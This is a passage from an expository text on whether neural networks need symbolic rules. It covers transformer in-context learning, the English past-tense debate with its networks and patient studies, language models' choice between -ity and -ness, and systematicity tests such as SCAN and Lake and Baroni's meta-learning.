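| Highly repetitive (α = 4) | 17.0% | 97.4% |

Guessing succeeds 10% of the time. Transformers showed nearly the same pattern as people, and both shifted from one strategy to the other at around α = 1. The 97.4% on the memory test is less impressive than it looks, because the test drew images with the same frequencies as training, so remembering one image was enough to answer about 93% of the questions. Still, the repetitive training clearly kept most people from learning the rule.

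Many learners acquired both strategies when their training combined varied and repeated images. Of 50 people, 17 did well on both tests, as did about 31 of 50 transformers. People who saw varied images before repeated ones applied the rule better than people who saw them in the opposite order, and they remembered the repeated images equally well. Transformers trained on one kind of image and then the other, however, lost whichever strategy they had learned first.

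This is a problem for Russin and colleagues' explanation. In the transformers that started with varied images, the three-step rule still worked when the repetitive phase began, so they should have made few errors, kept their weights almost unchanged and retained the rule. Instead, they gradually replaced it with memorised answers. Small errors may remain even when a network answers correctly, and the weight changes they cause may add up over thousands of training steps. In that case, successful in-context learning only slows in-weight learning and does not reliably protect what the network has already learned.

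Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield also examined how a small transformer applies the rule. One attention step attaches information about each image to the digit three places ahead. Another finds the digit carrying information about the central image and copies it. People who moved a small window around a blurred screen likewise tended to find the matching image and then its digit, but the researchers caution against concluding that people and transformers use the same algorithm.

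### What one network can tell us about two systems

Russin and colleagues show that one network with one set of weights can benefit from grouping in one task and from mixing in another. Before these results, it was reasonable to argue that this pattern required separate systems. Now the two effects can't establish on their own that the mind has separate modules, let alone that one of them is symbolic.

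However, blocking attention harms in-context learning while promoting in-weight learning, so the result does not support the view that there is only one kind of process. Russin and colleagues match in-context learning to the verbal system in COVIS and in-weight learning to the implicit system. Much of COVIS's distinction survives, but it now describes two ways of using one network rather than two separate networks. This is close to what Smolensky proposed in 1988, except that the network learns to use rules through practice on many tasks.

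The experiments remove one argument for adding a symbolic module to an AI system, since a transformer can learn to generalise from a few examples without one. They give a better reason to add something that protects old knowledge from new training, because people can learn a rule and then memorise repeated answers without losing the rule, which the transformers could not do. A separate memory might provide that protection, but it would not have to be symbolic.

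COVIS also explains findings that these networks do not address. Russin and colleagues' network receives each error immediately and has no response keys to swap, so it does not explain why a 2.5-second delay or a change of keys would matter more in the rotated task. If those effects persist in fairer comparisons between the tasks, they will remain evidence for a specialised brain system, though not for a symbolic one.

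## The English past tense: one network, or memory plus a rule

English-speaking children learn to distinguish regular verbs from irregular ones without anyone explaining the categories. Most verbs form the past tense by adding -ed, as in "walked". Fewer than two hundred do not, and many of these belong to loose families, such as "sing–sang" and "ring–rang". The regular pattern looks like a rule with a variable that can stand for any verb, while the irregular forms seem to be memorized. Since the same speakers use both patterns for the same purpose, psychologists could compare rules with associations without changing the task.

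Two observations seemed to show that children had the rule. In 1958 Jean Berko reported that children who learned an invented verb such as "rick" would often say "ricked", a form they could not have memorised. Children who have been saying "went" and "came" correctly also begin to say "goed" and "camed". Their accuracy on irregular verbs falls and then recovers over several years, in a U-shaped curve.

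Nobody supposed that a four-year-old could state the rule. Few adults can explain why the ending is pronounced "t" in "walked", "d" in "jogged" and as a separate syllable in "sweated". If speakers do apply a rule here, it is both symbolic and implicit, like the rules in the unconscious rule interpretation that Smolensky rejected.

### The 1986 network

Rumelhart and McClelland, in *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs* (1986), built a network that received the sound of a verb and produced the sound of its past tense. The network's input was an unordered set of units, each on or off, so they captured the order of sounds by breaking words into overlapping triples. "Cat" becomes #ka, kat and at#, where # marks the edge of the word. With 35 sounds there are 35³ = 42,875 possible triples, not counting those at word edges, so they used 460 coarser units that detect triples of sound features.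 Verbs that sound alike turn on many of the same units, so what the network learns about one carries over to the others.

Each of the 460 input units had a connection to each of 460 output units, which makes 211,600 weights. Output unit i turned on with probability

p_i = 1 / (1 + exp(−(net_i − θ_i) / T))

where net_i is the sum of the weights from the active input units, θ_i is the unit's threshold and T controls the randomness. If a unit stayed off when the correct past tense required it to be on, the training program raised the weights from the active inputs by 1 and lowered the threshold by 1. If the unit was wrongly on, it did the reverse. No unit stood for a word, a stem or an ending.

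### Where "goed" came from

A toy network with eight inputs and eight outputs shows how the errors arise. Input units 1 to 3 form one group, 4 to 6 a second, and 7 and 8 a third. Every pattern turns on one unit in each group. The regular output keeps the first two active units and swaps 7 with 8, so 2-4-7 becomes 2-4-8. The one exception is 1-4-7, which stays the same.

Rumelhart and McClelland first trained this network on the exception and one regular pair. After twenty rounds it got each output unit right about 90% of the time. Then they trained it on all eighteen pairs. Eight of the nine patterns that contain unit 7 now pushed the network towards answering 8, and within ten rounds it was giving the regular answer to the exception too. Corrections from the exception began to have much effect only once the network made few errors on the regular pairs. After 500 rounds it was nearly always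 right about the regular pairs and the exception.

The full network went through the same stages. It trained for ten rounds on ten very common verbs, eight of them irregular, then for 190 rounds on those ten and 410 more. For about twenty rounds after the new verbs arrived, regularised forms such as "gived" were stronger than the correct forms. The network also matched preschool children in details that nobody had built in. It was especially likely to regularise verbs such as "blow" and "know", and it tended to leave verbs ending in t or d unchanged.

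Pinker and Prince, in *On Language and Connectionism* (1988), objected that the curve came from the training schedule. Regular verbs made up 2 of the network's first 10 verbs and 336 of the full 420, so their share jumped from 20% to 80% exactly when the errors began. In transcripts of four children's speech, the regular share of verb vocabulary stayed near 50%, with no rise before the errors. Plurals show no such rise either, since nearly all English nouns are regular from the start, yet a boy called Adam said "feet" nine times in the recordings before he first said "foots".

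The objection is convincing against this explanation of when the errors start, but it supports the rule theory less than it seems to. Pinker and Prince themselves prefer the explanation that children first have to discover that "go" and "went" are forms of one verb. Until they do, neither a network nor a mechanism that looks for rules would have pairs to learn from. Kim Plunkett and Virginia Marchman later produced similar errors in networks whose vocabulary grew gradually, although critics disputed how closely those networks matched children.

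### "Membled" and the missing variable

Rumelhart and McClelland also gave the trained network 86 verbs it had never met. It sometimes extended the irregular families, producing "wept" for "weep" and "clung" for "cling" alongside "weeped" and "clinged". Its answers for the 72 regular verbs were mixed:

| Forms above the response threshold | Number of verbs |
|---|---|
| Only the correct form | 48 |
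| The correct form and an incorrect one | 12 |
| Only an incorrect form | 6 |
| None | 6 |

From these results, Rumelhart and McClelland counted 60 verbs with a correct answer, while Pinker and Prince counted 24 failures, including the twelve verbs with two answers. Some of the errors are unlike anything an adult would say. The network produced "membled" as well as "mailed" for "mail", and "toureder" as well as "toured" for "tour". It gave no clear answer for "jump" and "soak".

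Pinker and Prince explain such errors by the absence of a variable. A rule can be written as

past(x) = x + -ed

and whatever x is, it comes through intact. The network has no x. It has to rebuild every sound of "mail" from associations it formed with other verbs, so an unfamiliar combination can come out garbled even when the network has learned the ending perfectly well. Rumelhart and McClelland replied in advance that children aren't perfect rule-appliers either, since Berko's gave the regular form for only 51% of her invented verbs. But children grow up to be adults who can say "mailed" without hesitation.

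Some verbs sound identical but have different past tenses. The past tense of "ring" is "rang" for a bell but "ringed" for a city surrounded by walls, and the past tense of "wring" is "wrung". A network that receives only sounds cannot tell these verbs apart. Adding meaning to the input would help, but Pinker and Prince think the difference follows from a grammatical principle. In their view, irregular past tenses belong to verb roots, and "ring" in the sense of surrounding a city comes from a noun. Similarly, Americans in the 1920s began to say "joy-rided", although prescriptive grammarians advised them to say "joy-rode".

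### The memory-plus-rule account

The alternative is a division of labour. Irregular forms are in memory, and a rule supplies the rest:

past(x) = the stored form, if memory supplies one; otherwise x + -ed

A stored form blocks the rule, and a child says "goed" when the memory of "went" is still too weak to block it. The memory is associative, so frequency and resemblance both make forms easier to remember, which explains why irregular verbs are either very common or come in families. In effect, Pinker's account is a small hybrid system that keeps something like the 1986 network for the irregular verbs and adds a symbolic component for the regular ones.

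The division between memory and rule does not match the one between intuition and deliberation. Pinker and Prince point out that schools don't teach the spoken rule, and that people are more likely to imitate irregular patterns when they are joking or showing off, as when programmers called several VAX computers "VAXen". Here the associative system produces the self-conscious forms, and people apply the supposed rule without noticing.

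McClelland and Patterson, in *Rules or Connections in Past-Tense Inflections* (2002), draw three predictions from the memory-plus-rule account. Children should acquire the regular ending suddenly, the ending should apply uniformly whatever a verb sounds like or means, and brain damage should be able to impair the rule separately. A network account predicts the opposite in each case.

### Invented verbs, German plurals and patients

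Experiments with invented verbs initially supported the rule. People readily accept "splung" as the past tense of "spling", which resembles "cling" and "string", but not "nust" as the past tense of "nist". The regular ending did not seem to depend on such resemblance. People added it as reliably to the strange "ploamph" as to the ordinary "plip", and rated the results equally good once the experimenters adjusted for the strangeness of the verb itself. The 1986 network was much less reliable with strange verbs than with ordinary ones.

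Later evidence weakened the claim that the regular rule applies uniformly. Every English verb that ends in a sound like the last one in "laugh", "miss" or "wish" is regular, and in 2003 Adam Albright and Bruce Hayes found that people prefer the regular ending more strongly for invented verbs that end in these sounds. A single rule that applies to any verb doesn't explain this difference. Albright and Hayes explained it with a large set of rules, many of them narrow, each with its own record of reliability. Their result is evidence against a single all-purpose rule, but it doesn't show that people compare new verbs with stored ones.

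German allows a cleaner test because its supposed default is rare. Only a few per cent of German nouns take the plural -s, but speakers use it for surnames, abbreviations and many borrowed words. Gary Marcus and his colleagues argued in 1995 that a network would extend the most common ending to new nouns, whereas people extend the default. Connectionists replied that a network can learn a rare default if the common patterns each cover a compact region of sounds and leave the remaining sounds to the default. A second reply came from Ulrike Hahn and Ramin Nakisa, who found in 2000 that adding an -s rule to models that learned by similarity made them worse at predicting real German plurals.

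Kate McCurdy, Sharon Goldwater and Adam Lopez repeated the test with newer networks in *Inflecting when there's no majority* (2020). German speakers varied a great deal in how they made invented nouns plural, and they used two endings, -s and -en, more often when the nouns sounded untypical. The networks extended the ending people used most but failed to reproduce this shift. The human results don't fit a single default rule very well either, because two endings behaved like defaults.

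Researchers studied patients to see whether people can lose the ability to form one kind of past tense but keep the other. Michael Ullman and his colleagues reported in 1997 that people with Alzheimer's disease had more trouble with irregular verbs, while people with Parkinson's disease had more trouble with regular and invented ones. Two years later, Marc Joanisse and Mark Seidenberg obtained a similar contrast from a single network that represented both sound and meaning. Damage to its meaning units mostly affected irregular verbs, because "went" can't be predicted from the sound of "go". Damage to its sound units mostly affected invented verbs, which have no meaning and so depend on sound alone.

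Regular forms can also be harder to pronounce. "Stepped" ends in two consonants, while many irregular forms end in one. Helen Bird and her colleagues studied patients who did worse on regular verbs and found that the disadvantage disappeared when the regular and irregular forms were equally complex in sound. The patient evidence therefore fits an account with two sources of information, sound and meaning, at least as well as it fits one with a memory and a rule.

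### Newer networks, same verbs

In *Recurrent Neural Networks in Linguistic Theory*, Kirov and Cotterell (2018) returned to the problem with an encoder-decoder network, a design then common in machine translation. The network takes in a verb one sound at a time and produces the past tense the same way, so it doesn't need the unordered triples. They reported humanlike performance on invented verbs and concluded that the network overcame most of Pinker and Prince's criticisms.

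The second claim did not hold up well. Corkery, Matusevych and Goldwater (2019), in *Are we there yet?*, trained the same model repeatedly and found that its correlation with people's answers changed from one run to the next. Even when they treated each run as a separate person and combined the results, the model fit people's answers worse than an older rule-based model did. A network can evidently learn English verbs well without generalising from them as people do. The "membled" error was therefore a fault of the 1986 design, but high accuracy does not prove that a network forms the past tense the way people do.

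### Rules or analogies in a language model

A perfectly regular pattern can't reveal whether a system uses a rule or an analogy, since both give the same answers. *Derivational morphology reveals analogical generalization in large language models* (Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues, 2025) therefore examines a less regular part of English, the nouns formed from adjectives with -ity or -ness. Adjectives in -able nearly always take -ity and those in -ish take -ness, but those in -ive and -ous vary, as in "sensitivity" and "effectiveness".

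They gave 200 invented adjectives, such as "friquish" and "cormasive", to GPT-J, a language model whose training text is public. That allowed them to fit two simpler models to words from the same text. One was Albright and Hayes's rule learner. The other stores every known word and adds up similarities:

support for -ness = Σ_j n_j s(x, j)

Here x is the new adjective, j ranges over the stored adjectives that take -ness, and s is similarity. In the version based on word types, n_j is 1 for every word. In the version based on tokens, it is the number of times the noun appears in the training text.

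The invented word "pepulative" shows the difference. Among known adjectives in -lative, 88 nouns end in -ity and 27 in -ness, which favours "pepulativity". But "manipulativeness" occurs 1,544 times in the training text and "manipulativity" only 26 times. The token version therefore prefers "pepulativeness", and so does GPT-J. The table gives the percentage of GPT-J's choices that each model matched:

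| Adjective ending | Rules, types | Rules, tokens | Analogy, types | Analogy, tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| -able | 89.3% | 89.3% | 89.3% | 89.3% |
| -ish | 99.7% | 99.7% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| -ive | 65.8% | 66.2% | 62.2% | 68.8% |
| -ous | 65.7% | 61.3% | 61.0% | 70.3% |

Token-based analogy best predicts GPT-J's choices for both variable endings. For -ive, though, its lead over token-based rules is not statistically significant, and it fails to predict about three in ten choices.

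GPT-J might still use a rule for the regular endings and analogy for the others, as the memory-plus-rule account suggests. To check, Hofmann and colleagues measured how strongly GPT-J preferred a noun that occurs in its training text to one that doesn't, such as "selfishness" to "selfishity". If a rule generates these nouns afresh, how common each one is shouldn't affect the preference. But the preference was stronger for common nouns than for rare ones, and this was true of every ending they tested, including the most regular. With one prompt, GPT-J preferred "turgeishity" to "turgeishness", although no noun in -ishity appeared in the training data for the simpler models.

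Hofmann and colleagues conclude that rules handle none of the endings. The evidence excludes a system that builds every regular form by rule and remembers none, but not one that has a rule and also remembers common regular forms, because those memories would strengthen the preference in the same way. Pinker and Ullman allowed for such memories in people in 2002. Still, GPT-J's behaviour gives no positive reason to add a rule.

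### What people do with word counts

People and GPT-J seem to draw different analogies. Hofmann and colleagues asked 22 native speakers to choose nouns for the same invented adjectives. Analogy based on types (distinct words) matched the majority choice for 76% of the -ive words and 64% of the -ous words. GPT-J matched it for 63% and 50%, and GPT-4, a stronger model from 2023, for 44% and 40%. People apparently count how many different words follow a pattern and largely ignore how often each one occurs.

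People and GPT-J also treat rare words with familiar parts differently. People rate a word like "precancellation" as more familiar than its frequency would suggest, because they recognise its parts. Among 2,835 rare English words, GPT-J gave no such advantage to those with recognisable parts. Janet Pierrehumbert, one of Hofmann's co-authors, told Ravindran (2025) that language models probably need so much training text partly because they fail to build a humanlike mental lexicon.

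The distinction between types and tokens also matters for the 1986 network, whose training reflected type counts by design because it presented each of the 420 verbs equally often in the main phase. Pinker and Prince objected that this was unrealistic, since irregular forms outnumbered regular ones by about three to one in the speech of one child's parents. A learner that needs type counts has to derive them from speech that repeats some verbs more than others. A symbolic list of words could do this, but a network could also discount repetitions.

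Studies of newer models and other languages give mixed results. In *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy* (2025), models inflected invented words in Catalan, English, Greek and Spanish. Their accuracy tracked each language's number of speakers more closely than the complexity of its grammar, which suggests that accuracy depends on the amount of training text. However, each invented word was a real word with its first consonant changed, so a model could succeed by copying the ending of a rhyming word.

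Turkish and Finnish are harder, because one word can carry a long series of suffixes. In *Evaluating Morphological Compositional Generalization in Large Language Models*, Ismayilzada, Circi and colleagues (2025) found that the models' accuracy on invented roots was well below people's and dropped sharply as words became more complex. A rule that adds a suffix to any stem should work just as well on a stem that already has one.

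A model can also inflect real words correctly and still differ from people on invented ones. The Spanish verb "poner", to put, has an irregular stem in "pongo" and "ponga". *Character-aware Transformers Learn an Irregular Morphological Pattern Yet None Generalize Like Humans* (2026) compares transformers with 107 Spanish speakers who saw two forms of an invented verb and supplied a third. The transformers learned the pattern in real verbs, but none extended it to invented verbs as the speakers did. According to *Pseudowords as probes* (2026), large language models are also much less sensitive than people to the parts of invented words.

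### When similarity amounts to a rule

Analogy and rules are sometimes more alike than people in this debate assume. Kruschke's category model, which classifies items only by similarity, behaves as if it had a rule when all its attention is on one feature.

The choice between "a" and "an" is a good place to look for this, because it depends only on whether the next word begins with a vowel sound. *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (2026) tests it by editing the internal code for an invented word. The code is a list of numbers, z, and the researchers identified a direction d in it that carries the information about the first sound. They removed that component and added back an amount α of their choosing:

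z(α) = z − (zᵀd)d + αd

They then had the model translate a Chinese sentence containing the invented word, so that it had to choose an English article before writing the word. Across 500 invented words, changing α alone strongly shifted the choice between "a" and "an" in all three models they tested.

This is better evidence of something rule-like than any score on invented words, because the researchers changed one internal feature, left the rest of the word alone, and the behaviour changed accordingly. It shows that a language model's choice can depend on an abstract property of a word it has never seen. That property may not be the only influence, though, since GPT-J's "turgeishity" suggests that irrelevant sounds can still have some effect.

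For the past tense, similarity to known words explains the irregular families, the extra appeal of the regular ending for verbs like "miss", and GPT-J's choice of nouns. The U-shaped learning curve and the evidence from patients fit either account. The best evidence for a rule is that people easily add -ed to "ploamph" and use the rare -s plural for odd German nouns, even though few known words could guide them. To do either, they need an operation that works on a stem whatever it sounds like. Evidence from verbs alone has not settled whether a network can learn such an operation, with something inside it that serves as the variable x.

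## Carrying out new combinations of commands: the SCAN test

The regular past-tense rule adds one ending to one verb, but most instructions require people to combine several words, sometimes including one they have only just learned. Someone who learns that "to dax" means to hop on one leg can immediately dax twice, or walk and then dax. This ability to get new combinations of familiar parts right by knowing the rule for combining them is called systematic generalisation. Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that neural networks can't explain it, and researchers later tested their argument with a set of simple commands called SCAN.

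### The argument of 1988

Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988), in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, compare two ways of knowing a language. A tourist with a phrase book can learn any one sentence without learning the others. Native speakers are never like this, and Fodor and Pylyshyn think the same is true of thought. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Whoever can think that dogs chase cats can also think that cats chase dogs.
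2. A symbolic system explains why. It builds both thoughts from the same parts by the same rule, so a system that can build one can build the other.
3. In a neural network, the states that stand for the two thoughts need not share any parts. A network could therefore have one thought and lack the other.
4. A designer could close such gaps by making the network build structured symbols. But the network would then only implement a symbolic system, much as a computer's circuits implement a program.

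Fodor and Pylyshyn conclude that the mind, described at the level of thoughts, is not a neural network. *Systematicity redux* presents this as a dilemma in which networks either fail to explain systematic thought, or explain it by implementing symbols and so offer no alternative to symbols. Fodor and Pylyshyn do not object to networks as an account of how the brain implements symbols, or deny that someone could build a systematic network. They want to know what mechanism ensures that every mind is systematic.

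The second premise is weaker than it looks. Andreas (2020), in *Fodor & Pylyshyn 1998 Lake & Baroni 2018*, a lecture at MIT, points out that symbolic grammars can have gaps too. English allows "the cat sat on itself" but not "itself sat on the cat", and a grammar can capture this by using different categories for subjects and objects. A similar grammar could allow "dogs chase cats" but not "cats chase dogs". Fodor and Pylyshyn can correctly answer that people don't treat ordinary nouns this way, but then they also have to explain why people end up with systematic grammars, which is the explanation they demand from the other side.

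### Binding a word to its role

To represent "dogs chase cats", a network has to record which animal does the chasing. Smolensky worked out a general method in response to Fodor and Pylyshyn, and set it out in full in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (1990). Each word (a "filler") is a list of numbers, and so is each role. The network binds a filler to a role by multiplying every number in one list by every number in the other, and represents the whole sentence by adding up the bindings:

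sentence = Σ_i f_i ⊗ r_i

Here f_i is a filler, r_i is its role, and ⊗ is the tensor product, the name for this kind of multiplication. Suppose that

dogs = (1, 2)
cats = (3, 1)
chaser = (1, 1)
chased = (1, −1)

Each binding is a grid of four numbers. With a semicolon between the rows, the grids for "dogs chase cats" are

dogs ⊗ chaser = [1 1; 2 2]
cats ⊗ chased = [3 −3; 1 −1]
sum = [4 −2; 3 1]

"Cats chase dogs" comes out as [4 2; 3 −1], so the network can distinguish the two sentences. If it had added the words without binding them to roles, both sentences would have come out as (4, 3).

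To find out who is chasing, the network needs a list that gives 1 when multiplied by the chaser role and 0 when multiplied by the chased role, adding up the products each time. That list is (½, ½). Applying it to the rows of the first sentence gives

4 × ½ + (−2) × ½ = 1
3 × ½ + 1 × ½ = 2

The result is (1, 2), which is "dogs". The same calculation on the second sentence gives (3, 1), or "cats".

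Recovery is exact as long as no role's list is a weighted sum of the others. Two numbers per role are enough for two roles, but adding a third role for the verb would require a third number in each list. If a network has to hold more roles than it has room for, the fillers interfere with one another, but the network doesn't suddenly fail at a fixed limit.

Smolensky thought this was more than a way to implement a symbolic program. Every number in the grid combines contributions from more than one word. The 4, for instance, is 1 from "dogs" plus 3 from "cats". A network can process the whole grid at once, weighing many soft constraints, whereas a program would apply rules to one symbol at a time. He thought that a network built only to imitate such a program would be just as brittle.

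Fodor and Brian McLaughlin objected in 1990 that a written sentence physically contains its words, whereas the grid contains neither "dogs" nor "cats", so the words cannot cause anything. This seems too strict, since a network can recover the words and act on them. They also objected that nothing about neural networks requires them to bind words in this way. In *Connectionism and the problem of systematicity (continued)*, Fodor (1997) still argued that Smolensky's solution did not work.

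The second objection is harder to answer, because a suitable code makes systematic behaviour possible but the network also has to learn to use it. The past-tense network of 1986 had such a code and still produced "membled". *Analysis of distributed representation of constituent structure in connectionist systems* shows that the network's overlapping triples of sounds were already a kind of tensor product, with each sound as a filler and its neighbours as the role.

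### Commands and actions

Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, introduced SCAN to find out what networks learn in practice. The task is to translate a command into a series of actions:

| Command | Actions |
|---|---|
| jump | JUMP |
| jump left | LTURN JUMP |
| turn left twice | LTURN LTURN |
| jump opposite left and walk thrice | LTURN LTURN JUMP WALK WALK WALK |
| jump around right | RTURN JUMP RTURN JUMP RTURN JUMP RTURN JUMP |

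With 13 words and six actions, the grammar generates 20,910 commands, each with one correct answer. Anyone who wanted to write a program for SCAN would need only a few rules with variables, such as

actions(x and y) = actions(x) actions(y)
actions(x after y) = actions(y) actions(x)
actions(x twice) = actions(x) actions(x)

Lake and Baroni trained recurrent networks with the encoder-decoder design that Kirov and Cotterell used for verbs. They tried 180 configurations on several splits of the commands into training and test sets. The table gives the percentage of test commands for which the whole answer was correct.

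| What the test commands required | Best network overall | Best network on this test |
|---|---|---|
| A random fifth of all commands | 99.7% | 99.8% |
| 24 to 48 actions, after training on up to 22 | 13.8% | 20.8% |
| "Turn left" in combinations, after training on it alone | 90.0% | 90.3% |
| "Jump" in combinations, after training on it alone | 0.08% | 1.2% |

The random split is a weak test of whether the networks have learned the rules, because it leaves few new pieces in the test. When training covered only 4% of the commands, the best overall network got about 93% of the rest right. But even with 2% coverage, every command without "and" or "after" that occurred in the test had also occurred in training, on its own or as half of a longer command, so the network mostly had to join pieces it knew.

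For the "jump" test, the training set contained "jump" by itself and every combination of "walk", "run" and "look". A person who knows "walk", "walk twice" and "jump" can work out "jump twice", but the networks almost never could. They did well on "turn left" because they had seen its action, LTURN, combined with other actions in the answers to commands such as "walk left" (LTURN WALK). JUMP appeared only as the answer to "jump".

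Networks improved gradually as Lake and Baroni added combinations with "jump" to the training set. Accuracy on the remaining combinations was 38.3% with eight examples, 77.8% with 16 and 88.4% with 32. Someone who understood that "jump" works like "walk" should need one or two examples.

Even when the networks did well on "turn left", their errors were strange. In a typical run, the best overall network could carry out "jump right and turn left twice" but not "jump right and turn left". All 45 commands it got wrong combined another command with either "turn left" or "turn left thrice". Fodor and Pylyshyn had said we should expect arbitrary gaps like these from networks.

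Later experiments qualified these results without overturning them. *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018) tested new arrangements of words that the networks already knew well, such as "jump around right", and found that they succeeded more often but still did not follow a rule reliably. Convolutional networks generalised better than these networks, but according to *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) their errors were unsystematic, so they had not fully mastered any of the rules either. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) objected that SCAN does not necessarily test strong generalisation, and added the reverse task of recovering the command from the actions. Networks that did well in one direction did not always do well in the other.

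The test may also be unfair to networks. In the training data, JUMP occurred only by itself, so a network that learned this had learned something true, whereas people come to the task already knowing that one verb usually behaves like another. *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* (2019) built some of that knowledge into a network by keeping information about word order separate from the meanings of individual words. The network did much better on "jump" without any symbolic component, although its designers had supplied part of the solution.

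### Practising on thousands of small languages

In 2017 Lake and Baroni suggested another remedy, meta-learning on tasks with similar rules. They tried it in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023), using an ordinary transformer with about 1.4 million weights.

They first needed to know how people do, since earlier arguments had mostly relied on intuition. They taught 25 people a tiny artificial language whose words stand for coloured circles. "Dax" might be red, "wif" green and "lug" blue. Three other words are functions:

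| Instruction | Answer | What the function does |
|---|---|---|
| dax fep | red red red | Repeats the item three times |
| wif blicket dax | green red green | Puts the second item between two copies of the first |
| dax kiki lug | blue red | Reverses the order |

People studied 14 examples, which stayed on the screen, and then responded to ten new instructions. Some of these combined functions. For instance, "wif blicket dax kiki lug" gives blue, green, red, green, because "kiki" puts the color for "lug" before everything that "blicket" produces.

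The network's training consisted of 100,000 short lessons, or episodes, each with its own language. To make an episode, a program

1. pairs four words with colours at random;
2. invents three functions, choosing a word for each, whether it takes one or two inputs, and an arbitrary pattern for the output;
3. uses the resulting grammar to generate 14 study examples and ten questions.

One such function might turn "u lug x" into x u x u u. If "dax" means red and "wif" means green in that episode, "dax lug wif" means green, red, green, red, red. In another episode, "lug" might mean a colour.

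The network receives the study examples and a question together, but never the grammar. Training adjusts the weights to make the right answer more probable. Because word meanings change from one episode to the next, storing them in the weights is useless, so the weights have to encode a way of working out meanings from the examples and combining them. After training, Lake and Baroni froze the weights and gave the network the language that people had learned, which was not among the practice languages.

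### People and the network on the same language

Choosing its most probable answer each time, the best of ten trained networks got everything right. The same transformer without the practice episodes, trained only on the 14 study examples, got nothing right. To compare the trained network with people, Lake and Baroni drew answers at random according to the probabilities it gave them:

| | People | Network |
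|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 80.7% | 82.4% |
| Correct when the answer was longer than any studied | 72.5% | 77.8% |
| Errors that gave each word one circle | 24.4% | 56.3% |
| Errors on "kiki" that kept the original order | 23.3% | 13.8% |

The similarity in overall accuracy is less impressive than it seems, because Lake and Baroni trained the network to make mistakes. In 20% of training cases, a rate chosen to match human accuracy, the target was a wrong answer of a kind that people give. About half of these wrong answers gave each word one circle, which probably explains why the network made this error more than twice as often as people did. The network's ability to learn a new language from 14 examples is more informative, because it had to work out what the words meant.

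Fit to people's answers also doesn't distinguish neural networks from symbolic models. Lake and Baroni compared models by the logarithm of the probability each gave to all the human responses, where closer to zero is better. The network scored −358.1, almost the same as the −357.2 of a symbolic model that knew the correct grammar and made the same kinds of mistakes as people. A symbolic model whose only mistakes were random lapses did much worse, at −538.8.

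The network had a clearer advantage in a test that gave no examples. Another 29 people guessed the meanings of instructions such as "fep fep" and "fep wif". Most gave each word its own colour and kept the circles in the order of the words. After training on some of these people's guesses, the network predicted the others' guesses better than a symbolic model with the same three preferences: one circle per word, circles in word order, and different meanings for different instructions. People's guesses evidently follow patterns beyond those three preferences.

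### Back to SCAN

For SCAN, Lake and Baroni made practice episodes by shuffling the meanings of some words. "Jump" might mean WALK in one episode and LOOK in the next, while words such as "twice" and "after" kept their meanings. At test time the words had their original meanings, and the study examples always included "jump" with the answer JUMP.

| Test | Same transformer without practice | With practice |
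|---|---|---|
| "Jump" in combinations | 0.73% | 99.78% |
| New uses of "around right" | 48.87% | 99.96% |
| New uses of "opposite right" | 0% | 99.94% |

The shuffling solves the problem by changing the training data to include information the network lacked in 2017. The word "jump" and the action JUMP now appear in many combinations, though generally not with each other, so the data no longer suggest that either occurs only alone. This is a fair way to teach a network that verbs are interchangeable, but it means the network no longer has to infer this for itself.

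Practice did not help the network with commands that required longer answers than those in training, and it got every one of them wrong. In COGS, a similar test of translating English sentences into logical notation, its error rate was 0.87% on new words but 100% on sentences with new, more complex structures. Fodor and Pylyshyn distinguish systematicity from productivity, the ability to keep building longer and more complex expressions, and the two are also separate in this network.

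Even so, it often got longer answers right in the artificial language, where the rules changed from one practice episode to the next. Lake and Baroni's explanation is that meta-learning works when a new episode resembles the practice episodes, even if the question is unlike any of the episode's study examples, but doesn't extend to new kinds of episode. The meta-trained network that placed coloured animals on a grid had the same limitation.

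### The grammar behind the practice

A symbolic program generated every practice episode for the artificial language, so a defender of symbolic models could object that Lake and Baroni moved the grammar from the network into the training data. No child receives 100,000 lessons in randomly generated languages, and the experiment doesn't show how a learner would get systematic practice without a systematic teacher.

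Lake and Baroni concede that children don't learn this way, and say they are modelling adults' skills, not how adults acquire them. They defend the broader idea that incentive and practice can improve systematicity. Children get better at learning words as they grow, and people need years of schooling to master algebra or programming. In *Is human compositionality meta-learned?*, Russin, McGrath and colleagues (2024) develop this into a hypothesis about the brain. Slow learning may produce a second, faster learning process, and the ability to combine parts may belong to that faster process.

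The reply works for a designer who wants to know what a machine must contain, because the finished network uses no grammar program, just as a person who learned arithmetic from a calculator doesn't have a calculator in their head. The reply works less well as an account of how people first became systematic. Natural language could supply the practice, since children hear the same words in many combinations, but this leaves unexplained how people were able to produce that language.

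### What language models add

Although language models train on an enormous amount of human text, Lake and Baroni reported in 2023 that preliminary tests suggested systematicity was still a challenge, or at least an open question, for models such as GPT-4. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so this result is weak evidence about current models.

By 2022, SCAN was no longer a serious obstacle for language models that received the right help. That year, Denny Zhou and colleagues at Google showed an OpenAI model 14 examples of how to split commands into simpler ones and build up the answer. The model then solved at least 99% of SCAN on every split, including the one with longer answers. With ordinary examples of step-by-step reasoning, it solved only 16%. The failure on long commands is therefore not a limit of neural networks in general, and much depends on whether the network can write down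 partial results. But SCAN has been public since 2017, and a recent model may have been trained on both the commands and their solutions, so a high score is weak evidence of systematicity.

Invented words avoid part of this problem. Language models' trouble with long series of Turkish and Finnish suffixes resembles the failure on SCAN's longer commands. Building larger combinations seems harder for networks than using a new word in a familiar pattern.

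### Both sides of the dilemma

One side of Fodor and Pylyshyn's dilemma is that networks are not systematic. The 2017 results supported this, but the 2023 results show that networks can be systematic. An ordinary transformer with no symbolic component can learn a new word from one example and use it correctly in thousands of combinations. But Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted the architecture to explain why minds are systematic, and here it doesn't. The same architecture got 0.73% or 99.78% of the "jump" commands right, depending on how Lake and Baroni trained it, so the explanation has to come mainly from the training. Whether this is a defect depends on how systematic people are. People got about a fifth of the questions wrong in an artificial language with seven words, and a theory that guaranteed correct combinations would need something more to explain their mistakes.

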